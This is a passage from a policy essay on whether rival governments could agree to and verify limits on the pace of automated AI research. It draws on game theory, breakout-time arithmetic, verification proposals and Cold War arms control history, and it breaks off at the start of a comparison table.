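| It keeps to the baseline alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | −4 |

However large c is, a state never gains by being careful alone, because both states suffer the full harm c as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful state comes first. This assumption is harsher than the one in the threshold model of Roussel and colleagues, where a state that is frightened enough would pause alone because its own system might win and be safe. The harsher assumption fits dangers that come from the rush itself, such as war, better than it fits loss of control, which depends on whose system wins.

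Fearon doubts that a trust game would cause two governments much trouble. If both prefer joint restraint and only need to know that the other does too, he thinks they should be able to resolve this by talking. Abraham and colleagues also want ways to verify what each side is doing, and their payoffs support this. With c at 40, a state that intended to accelerate would still want its rival to hold back, since it would get 44 instead of 20. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest state, so its rival could not use the promise to tell which kind of state it faced.

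### What beliefs about timing change

Governments can revise their decisions, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two states choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the states collect the payoffs from their current AI.

If two states in a repeated prisoner's dilemma knew the number of rounds in advance, restraint would collapse. Both would cheat in the last round because neither could be punished afterward. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A confident shared forecast of the month AGI would arrive could therefore undermine an agreement between them. If the end date is unknown, the threat of later punishment can hold the agreement together.

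In the first version of the repeated game, each state picks a pace and sticks to it. If v stands for what a state earns in each round before AGI, joint caution is stable when:

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < v(both careful) − v(accelerating alone)

With c at 10, the expression in square brackets is 14. If p is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average, and joint caution must yield only about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If p is 0.5, AGI takes two rounds on average, and joint caution must yield 14 more per round. Abraham and colleagues therefore list a low chance of AGI in any given round among the conditions that make cooperation easier.

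The same formula gives the opposite result for a government that fears the danger more than it values the prize. With c at 40, the bracket is −16. Suppose accelerating alone earns 2 more per round than joint caution, which seems likely for companies with products to sell. Joint caution then holds if AGI is two rounds away on average, but fails if it is ten rounds away, because the profits along the way outweigh a distant danger. Short timelines can therefore strengthen restraint between governments that are mainly afraid, even though they weaken it between governments that mainly want to win.

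In the other version, the two states agree to be careful, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Suppose joint caution earns 3 per round, accelerating alone earns 5 and joint acceleration earns 1, with c at 10 again. If AGI is ten rounds away on average, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and breaking it 65. If AGI is two rounds away on average, keeping the agreement is worth only 63 and breaking it still 65, because there are too few rounds left to punish a state that cheats.

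The model probably makes punishment look more effective than it would be. It treats p as fixed, so a state that accelerates is more likely to come first but doesn't bring AGI any closer. A state that secretly automated its AI research would be trying to bring AGI closer, and its rival would have less time to respond. The model also assumes that both states know and agree on all the payoffs. In later work for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared risks that build up over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

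### When one violation ends the contest

Rivals usually sustain an agreement that no court can enforce by punishing cheating in later rounds. The payoffs per round are the same as before, with 3 for joint restraint, 5 for cheating and 1 for a joint race. The arrival of AGI is left out for now. If each state applies a discount factor of 0.9, every round is worth 90 per cent as much as the one before, and permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. A state that cheats gets 5 now, but its rival responds by racing for ever, so each later round brings only 1. Those later rounds are worth 9 today, so cheating is worth 14 in total. The threat of retaliation is therefore enough to deter cheating, as it would be at any discount factor above 0.5.

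Now suppose that cheating wins the whole contest with probability q before the rival can respond, and that winning is worth 60 from the next round onwards. Cheating is then worth:

5 + 0.9 × [60q + 10(1 − q)] = 14 + 45q

This is more than 30 once q passes about 0.36. Retaliation fails because a state that has lost the contest can't carry it out.

More patience would barely help. A prize of 60 is equivalent to 6 in every later round, so a state that cares more about the future also cares more about winning. However patient it is, it gains by cheating once q passes 0.4. Fearon makes a similar point with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. How often they expect to meet makes no difference, because whoever is shot first will not be alive to retaliate.

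The danger of losing control can restore the incentive to keep the agreement. Suppose that cheating also carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe valued at −100, in which case the state gets nothing else. If q is 0.5, the value of cheating falls from 36.5 to about 16, below the 30 from restraint. Cheating would be better only if q exceeded 0.87. Even a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would make restraint slightly better when q is 0.5.

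All this assumes that the rival is keeping the agreement. Suppose instead that a state learns its rival has started to cheat and has an even chance of winning outright if nobody opposes it. The state gets 0 while its rival cheats, and 0 forever if it loses. Suppose also that racing in response prevents an outright win, and that the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent whether or not the state races.

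| What the state believes | Value of holding back | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival is holding back, and cheating can't win outright | 30 | 14 |
| Its rival is holding back, and cheating wins half the time | 30 | 36.5 |
| Its rival is holding back, cheating wins half the time, and there is a 15% chance of catastrophe | 30 | 16 |
| Its rival is already cheating, and there is a 15% chance of catastrophe either way | −11.2 | −6.5 |

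In the last row, both choices are terrible, but racing is less so. A state that won't cheat first because it fears catastrophe may therefore still join a race that it thinks has begun. A false alarm could then destroy an agreement that both sides wanted to keep.

Jervis suggests breaking one large deal into a series of small ones, so that cheating gains little each time and each side can see whether the other has complied. For AI research, this would mean keeping q low at every step. Whether that is possible depends on how much a state could achieve by cheating before its rival noticed.

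### Rushing or striking first

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the United States and China are already in the situation in the last row. It says that whichever state builds AGI first will win almost everything, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. Like Tan, it concludes that a rational state will ignore a danger everyone shares, but that is true only if the state is sure its rival will go ahead.

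Instead of rushing, a government could attack its rival's laboratories or data centres. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They found it relatively more likely that a state would start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, even though the trailing state seems to have more to fear. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may have better weapons, whereas a trailing state would have to start a war over something that might never exist.

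Fearon's model helps to explain why nuclear powers would hesitate to attack. The declining state in the model attacks when war would do it damage equal to 10 per cent of everything at stake, but it would accept even a very bad peace if the damage exceeded 40 per cent. A nuclear war would almost certainly do more damage than that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organization, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also expect fear of reprisal to restrain states for as long as nuclear deterrence lasts. Rendall and colleagues question whether an attack could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

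A government has less to lose from attacks that fall short of war. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller points out that a large missile strike would be obvious, but that a government might be able to hide its role in sabotage, a cyberattack or an assassination. Threats of retaliation don't work well if the victim can't tell whom to punish. A covert campaign against laboratories is therefore more plausible than an open war, though it could still lead to one. Rendall and colleagues also worry that an AI race would add to existing tension over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

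Mueller warns that leaders might attack because of a mistaken belief about what AGI can do. The newsletter Import AI concludes from a later version of the RAND paper on preventive attack that if the risk of an attack grows when leaders believe in powerful AI, telling them about powerful AI could be dangerous. Supporters of a limit have to convince governments that an intelligence explosion is possible, but a convinced government has a stronger reason both to negotiate and to strike.

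Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, thinks the most dangerous time is a long and ambiguous period before AGI, when states don't know how far along their rivals are. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would end this uncertainty sooner. In the same volume, Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the danger. Kreps's argument is still a problem for a limit on pace, which would lengthen the ambiguous period. To make up for the extra years of suspicion, a limit would have to give each government a much clearer view of the other's research.

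## Whether cheating would be seen in time

A limit reassures a government only if the government would discover a rival's cheating early enough to do something about it. Breakout time is how long a secret violation needs before it yields an advantage that the others can no longer undo. The condition for a limit to reassure is therefore:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

### How long a cheat would need

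Nobody can measure the breakout time for automated AI research, but an example shows what it depends on. Suppose that software improves threefold a year under the limit, that a hundredfold edge in software would be decisive, and that one state secretly runs its research at ten times the permitted pace. Its rival keeps improving at the permitted pace, so the edge grows at nine times that pace:

breakout time = ln 100 / [(10 − 1) × ln 3] = 0.47 years, or about 5.6 months

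A state that cheated at three times the permitted pace would need about 2.1 years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cheating at 10 times the permitted pace | Cheating at 3 times the permitted pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 5.6 months | 2.1 years |
| A tenfold edge is decisive | 2.8 months | 1.0 year |
| A thousandfold edge is decisive | 8.4 months | 3.1 years |
| Permitted progress doubles software efficiency every 4.5 months | 3.3 months | 1.2 years |

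The breakout time depends most on the cheat's pace. Raising that pace from three to ten times the permitted rate divides the breakout time by 4.5, while raising the lead needed for a decisive advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles it. The hundredfold figure is a pure assumption. If no software lead could defeat a nuclear power, the breakout time would be infinite, but a frightened government would use its own figure.

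The example also assumes the cheater works at full speed from the first day. With the feedback loop Chan and colleagues estimate, newly automated research would start at today's pace and accelerate. After a year, the cheater would be only twice as good as a rival that stayed at today's pace, but it would be ten times as good after 16 months and a hundred times as good after 18. Inspectors would have longer to find the violation, but there would be little to notice for most of that time.

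Detection also depends on luck. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a violation each month, and responding takes two months. A state cheating at ten times the permitted pace has to stay hidden for 3.6 months to succeed, and has a 45 per cent chance of doing so. At three times the pace, it has to stay hidden for 23 months, and its chance is below 1 per cent. In the earlier example of an agreement that rests on retaliation, cheating was worthwhile once its chance of outright success passed about 36 per cent. To keep the chance below that level, inspectors would need a monthly detection chance of about 25 per cent against a state cheating at ten times the pace, but only about 4 per cent against one cheating at three times the pace.

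The response may take more than two months, because officials would have to agree that the evidence was good enough and then do something that worked. After three months at ten times the permitted pace, the cheat's software would be about 12 times better. A rival that then matched the cheat's pace would only keep the gap from widening, so the response would have to stop the violation or make up for the gap in some other way.

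### What outsiders can observe

The physical side of AI is fairly easy to watch. Advanced chips come from a handful of companies, and the data centres that house them are large and use a lot of electricity. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies make foreign computing power a priority. They could combine satellite images and infrared sensing with chip sales records, intercepted communications and human sources.

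Finding out how a rival uses its chips is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that even spying and cyberattacks could give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of everything its rival's data centres compute. A data centre running AI agents looks much the same from outside whether the agents are writing software for a bank or improving a training method. Chan and colleagues warn that a lot of automation could happen before outsiders knew about it.

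Automated research is harder to check than a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for months and can be measured against a numerical limit in a treaty. Automated research consists of running existing models and many smaller experiments, often on machines the treaty would allow. A limit might also depend on who did the work. The same improvement to a training method could be legal if a person designed it and a violation if an AI system did, and the finished code might not show which.

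Most work on verification has concentrated on the easier problem of monitoring chips and training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers finding chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that test results are authentic. It uses the amount of training computation as a proxy for danger. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions that states might want to ban the use of AI for research that could set off uncontrolled AI development, but leaves detecting such use to future work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends methods for checking training to the large-scale running of models and lists the remaining technical problems.

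### A draft agreement

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows how much a government might have to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The halt is meant to come before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. The draft measures training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

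| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods only |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
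| Research towards more capable general AI, or research that would undermine the checks | Restricted |

The upper threshold is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the threshold. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these rules, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Scher and colleagues don't think governments could rely on each other's declarations, because each would assume the other was hiding chips. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access.

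The restrictions on research are the most controversial part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues say they regret having to include them. They did so because the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Thresholds for computation therefore work only while research stays slow. The draft's two training thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. At threefold a year, a run small enough to need no approval could after 4.2 years achieve what now takes a run at the upper threshold. If research went ten times as fast, this would take five months.

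Governments would check compliance with the research restrictions through intelligence, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But automation weakens this check, since a project that needs fewer people has fewer people who might report it.

Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understand the stakes, which could undermine the agreement. They also concede that leaving chips intact could make the breakout time too short. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and hope that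 strong checks and a willingness to enforce them will be enough.

Their draft may already be partly out of date. It mainly controls training because it assumes the halt will come before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues write that if an AI system could already substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require more invasive measures. That possibility was largely hypothetical when they published in November 2025. Anthropic has since handed a substantial share of its research to Claude, so a treaty signed today would probably need those measures.

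### Inspections that reveal too much

Even a state that intends to comply may reject more intrusive inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that could arm and another that wants to be sure it hasn't. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage and prefers exploiting it to keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions.

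In their model, this conflict prevents agreement. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, even if cheating was very tempting and the response to it slow. With perfect inspections, a state would know as soon as its rival cheated. It would then face the same race it would have faced without a deal, and in the meantime both would have saved the cost of racing. This suggests that a limit could be worth having even if it failed the test of breakout time. But the state would have to restart its own research as quickly as its rival had, which might be difficult after years of restraint.

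Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worse when the banned activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when it happens near other secrets. They compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on building the weapons themselves. A few large plants produce the material, slowly and in ways that are difficult to disguise. Building the weapon is a smaller job that a state could do quickly at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more. In these respects a large training run is like producing the material, and automated AI research is more like building the weapon.

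AI laboratories have an additional problem, because inspectors need to examine what the laboratories want to keep secret. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, because it feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow its government. A laboratory would have to worry that the findings would help a rival build the same system.

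The leading state has more to lose in this way, since its methods are worth more to the trailing state than the trailing state's methods are to it. But Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are riskier for closed governments, which have more to hide, and for facilities with a military role. Beijing might therefore resist inspections for reasons that have little to do with AI. Both governments would also worry that detailed knowledge of their data centres could help a rival plan sabotage.

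Faster cheating makes this harder. In the earlier example, inspectors needed a 4 per cent chance each month of detecting a state that cheated at three times the permitted pace, and a 25 per cent chance if it cheated at ten times. A laboratory might accept the occasional visits that gave a 4 per cent chance but refuse the permanent access needed for 25 per cent. The agreement would then become unworkable as automation improved, even if both governments still wanted it.

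Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors sometimes miss a violation but never report one that hasn't happened. This assumption is unrealistic for automated AI research, because permitted and forbidden work look so similar. If the checks had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in five years would be 70 per cent. Since a false alarm could start a race, inspectors would need a way to resolve suspicions before either side acted on them.

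States could do without inspections if they limited only what they can see from outside, such as the number or size of data centres, but those limits would hurt civilian users. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma for arms control, since almost all technology has both military and civilian uses and governments don't want to lose the civilian ones. IFP similarly thinks that a reliable agreement on AI would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres with today's tools, so an attempt to slow the most dangerous research could turn into a general pause. A full halt is thus easier to check than a cap on pace, but states would have to give up much more.

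### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Harack and colleagues think technology could make this conflict much less severe. They judge that states could not verify rules about the work done in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion despite some deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that software will improve rapidly and that the rules will have to cover small data centres and secret military work. Their scheme has four steps:

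1. While a data centre works, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix which code and data it used without revealing them.
2. The operator later sends the actual code and data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, then test whether it followed the rules.
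4. Only the result leaves the building.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments, and new devices attached to a data centre's network could also produce them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices of this general kind within months, perhaps using older manufacturing methods that both states could observe. But they say nobody knows how difficult or expensive the network version would be on a large scale. Adding new functions to the AI chips would take years, and a suspicious government could not check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

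The scheme would still depend on people. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware in every data centre covered by the agreement and then monitor it continuously. Intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared data centres.

Governments would also have to agree on what the computers should test. Checking whether a training run exceeded a fixed size is fairly simple, but deciding whether an agent's work counted as AI research would often require judgement. Harack and colleagues list this kind of problem as future work, because methods for checking models would have to extend to algorithms' code and to exchanges with running models. They leave open whether people should review unclear cases. Human review would help resolve false alarms, but it would expose some of the secrets the scheme is meant to protect.

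Five years may also be too long. Even if governments had begun when the report appeared in July 2025, the system would not be ready until 2030, about two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

### What companies could report now

Simpler measures could begin sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee it. The table shows seven that would be useful for a limit.

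| Indicator | What it could show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| How a company divides its computing power | Whether more of it goes to running AI systems for internal research | Systems that classify each use |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing people | Companies need to calculate and report it |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people | Someone needs to collect the existing data |
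| What AI systems may do without human approval | How much independence they have | Definitions, and regular updates from every team |
| Use of AI in major research decisions | Whether people still set the direction | A list of major decisions, and surveys when companies make them |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether oversight needs to increase | An agreed definition and ways to detect attempts |
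| Computation needed to reach a fixed test score | How fast software is improving | Calculations from existing data, and perhaps new tests |

Different limits would need different indicators. Records of what AI systems may do without approval would help check a rule that people must approve certain steps. Checking a cap on pace would depend more on the indicator in the last row, which measures the same kind of software progress as the breakout example. None of the indicators is reliable alone. For example, a company might employ fewer researchers because it was short of money.

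*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. This would help the US government understand American laboratories, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust the figures. Outsiders could roughly check a few of them, including the number of researchers and the division of computing power, against estimates from public sources.

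Governments don't yet receive this information reliably even from their own companies. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest requiring standard reports and perhaps placing independent auditors inside companies, much as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear plants.

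### Building the missing tools

IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for detecting cheating, even by an optimistic count, and considers none of the main methods mature. One method would infer the type of work a data centre is doing from limited measurements such as its power use. Another would repeat a small sample of the data centre's computations to check that they matched what the operator had declared. In a third, a trusted AI system would examine sensitive records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement and then erase its memory. For this third method, two rival governments would first have to agree on an AI system that both could trust.

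IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would pay for research, give engineers access to expensive hardware and coordinate construction of a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It would also run a contest in which teams made mock agreements about the use of small computing clusters. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would give governments evidence they now lack of how often the checks fail against people trying to defeat them.

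There is a precedent for paying for such research in advance. The US defence research agency ran Project Vela to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. IFP wants the agency's successor to do the same for AI. IFP expects intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments needed an agreement before the new tools were ready. Those agencies are probably better at finding a hidden data centre than at discovering what a known one is being used for, and a state could do a lot of automated research in known data centres.

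## What earlier limits on weapons show

Rivals have tried before to limit weapons they could not fully monitor. Between 1946 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over atomic bombs, missiles with several warheads, missile defences and biological weapons. The results varied widely, depending largely on whether governments thought the weapon decisive, whether one side was ahead, and whether either side could detect cheating by the other.

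### The Baruch Plan

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how ideas like these moved from scientists' memos into official policy.

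Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants also expected it to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but such fuel later proved technically impossible.

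Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose as his negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He concluded from this early estimate of breakout time that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

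Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he wanted states to ban atomic weapons first and consider ways of ensuring compliance only afterwards. Under the terms reported at the time in the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, governments would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Each government would therefore have punished its own violations.

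Each order favoured the side that proposed it. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only its uranium and its secret research to bargain with, and that the plan asked it to reveal both at once. The United States could then have left the agreement and kept the information, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Inspectors would also have learned which sites to bomb, an example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman later modelled.

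The two sides argued most about the formal veto in the UN Security Council, though the veto mattered much less. Wallace pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. At the end of December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

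Putting the plan's steps in a fairer order might not have saved it. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's cables to show that he followed the negotiations closely. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies, after Americans criticised the Soviet position for lacking them. Holloway doubts that this meant Stalin wanted a deal. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

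American officials had their own reasons to let the talks fail. Many thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and made up for their shrinking army in Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, close to when Bush and Conant had predicted, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

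The monopoly also led to calls for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Several American generals favoured one between 1945 and 1949, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the government held back partly because the public was tired of war and Soviet forces would probably have invaded Western Europe. Overconfidence may also have helped, since officials who believed they were far ahead saw less need to strike, but the same belief made them less interested in a deal.

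### Multiple warheads

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals. That May they concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with two agreements. One, the Interim Agreement, capped the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The State Department (1972) described it to President Nixon as "limited in scope and time".

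The United States began deploying MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) in 1970. These allow one missile to attack several targets, which makes it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 of the other side's and has none left. With ten, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 200 and still have 800.

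The Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs in 1972, so the American government had to decide whether to give up its advantage. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, describes a fight between State Department officials who wanted a ban and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. It concludes that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger kept MIRVs to restore American nuclear superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. American officials valued the 1972 accords partly because they interrupted Soviet missile programmes without limiting MIRVs. Nixon and Kissinger also cared more about having a deal before the 1972 election than about its details, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze.

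The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and put them on larger missiles, which could carry more. The newest American land-based missile had three warheads, while the three new Soviet types had four, six and ten, according to General Edward Rowny, who represented the US military chiefs in the next round of talks (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, *Edward L. Rowny*). Rowny opposed the treaty that came out of those talks, and his comparison leaves out submarines, where the United States was stronger. But American officials of several views shared his worry about the Soviet missiles. One insider recalls in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that Soviet MIRVs threatened to put America's land-based missiles at risk by the early 1980s. In the decade after SALT I, the two countries added 12,000 warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*.

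In December 1974, after a summit in Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog by arms control specialists, considers such regrets less than candid because they came from the people who had allowed MIRVs to spread.

The regret also came only after the United States had lost its lead. In 1970, a ban on flight tests, which each side could observe from a distance, would have been much easier to verify than a later limit on warheads hidden inside missiles. But the Soviet Union might have refused a test ban that left only the United States with a proven design. A leading state can therefore wait too long to propose a limit, or propose one while its rival still has good reason to refuse.

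SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, but the number of warheads on each launcher grew. The limits now proposed on chips or the size of training runs could similarly lose their value as software improves.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The other agreement of May 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. A working national defence would have threatened the rival's ability to retaliate, giving the rival reason to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) gives this as the main danger of such systems. Each side therefore risked spending heavily on a defence that left it no safer.

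The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned nationwide missile defences, along with any based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* gives the final limit as one site with 100 interceptor missiles for each country. The original text allowed two sites, but the governments reduced this to one in 1974.

The ABM Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's compliance without admitting inspectors. Under Article XII, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, each would use its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and would not interfere with the other's. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*, they also promised not to obstruct this monitoring by deliberate concealment and set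 up a joint commission for compliance questions.

Satellites were enough to monitor the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because a national missile defence needed huge radars and many launch sites, which took years to build. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983, before it was working, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. One radar could not have protected the whole country, so the United States had plenty of time to respond and the treaty survived. Outsiders would probably have much less warning of secret automated AI research, which needs no new construction.

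The United States also gave up less than it might seem, because its officials knew in 1972 that Congress would not pay for the full defence system they had planned. Neither side had, or was close to having, a defence that could stop a large attack. Rivals can agree on a limit more easily when both doubt that they could gain the advantage it rules out.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was in force from 3 October 1972 until 13 June 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. Russia was by then far weaker than the Soviet Union had been. This is a mild case of the commitment problem, since the stronger state left when the treaty no longer suited it.

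Limits on missile defences brought smaller benefits than some supporters had hoped. Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, had assumed that they would reduce the pressure to build more missiles. The blog Arms Control Wonk argues that MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, were enough to keep the arms race going at full speed anyway.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

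The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. Nixon announced the end of the programme on 25 November 1969, and the military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed biological ones to deter an attack. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons and that the Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then helped negotiate the final text.

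The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes. It does not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could consult the other members or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

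The Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons programme at the same time as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In about 1972, top leaders approved research into using genetic engineering to create more effective bacteria and viruses (NDU Press, 2016). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the resulting programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization.

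Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in October 1989, about 17 years after the decision. The University of Maryland (2013) identifies him as the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, though Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

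Proposals for an AI treaty often rely on whistleblowers, and the Soviet bioweapons programme is a discouraging precedent. It had thousands of staff but stayed largely hidden for 17 years, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. But the Soviet Union was a closed dictatorship, so a leak from an American company would probably come much sooner.

Without inspections, innocent states could not easily disprove accusations either. The Soviet Union had been accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, including in the Korean War. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, describes all of these accusations as fabrications.

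The Soviet programme also endangered Soviet citizens. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and, determined to have the weapon, continued the work despite the accident.

### How the four cases compare

| Case | Did governments think it decisive? | Was one side ahead? | Could the other side see cheating? | Result |
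|---|---|---|---|---|
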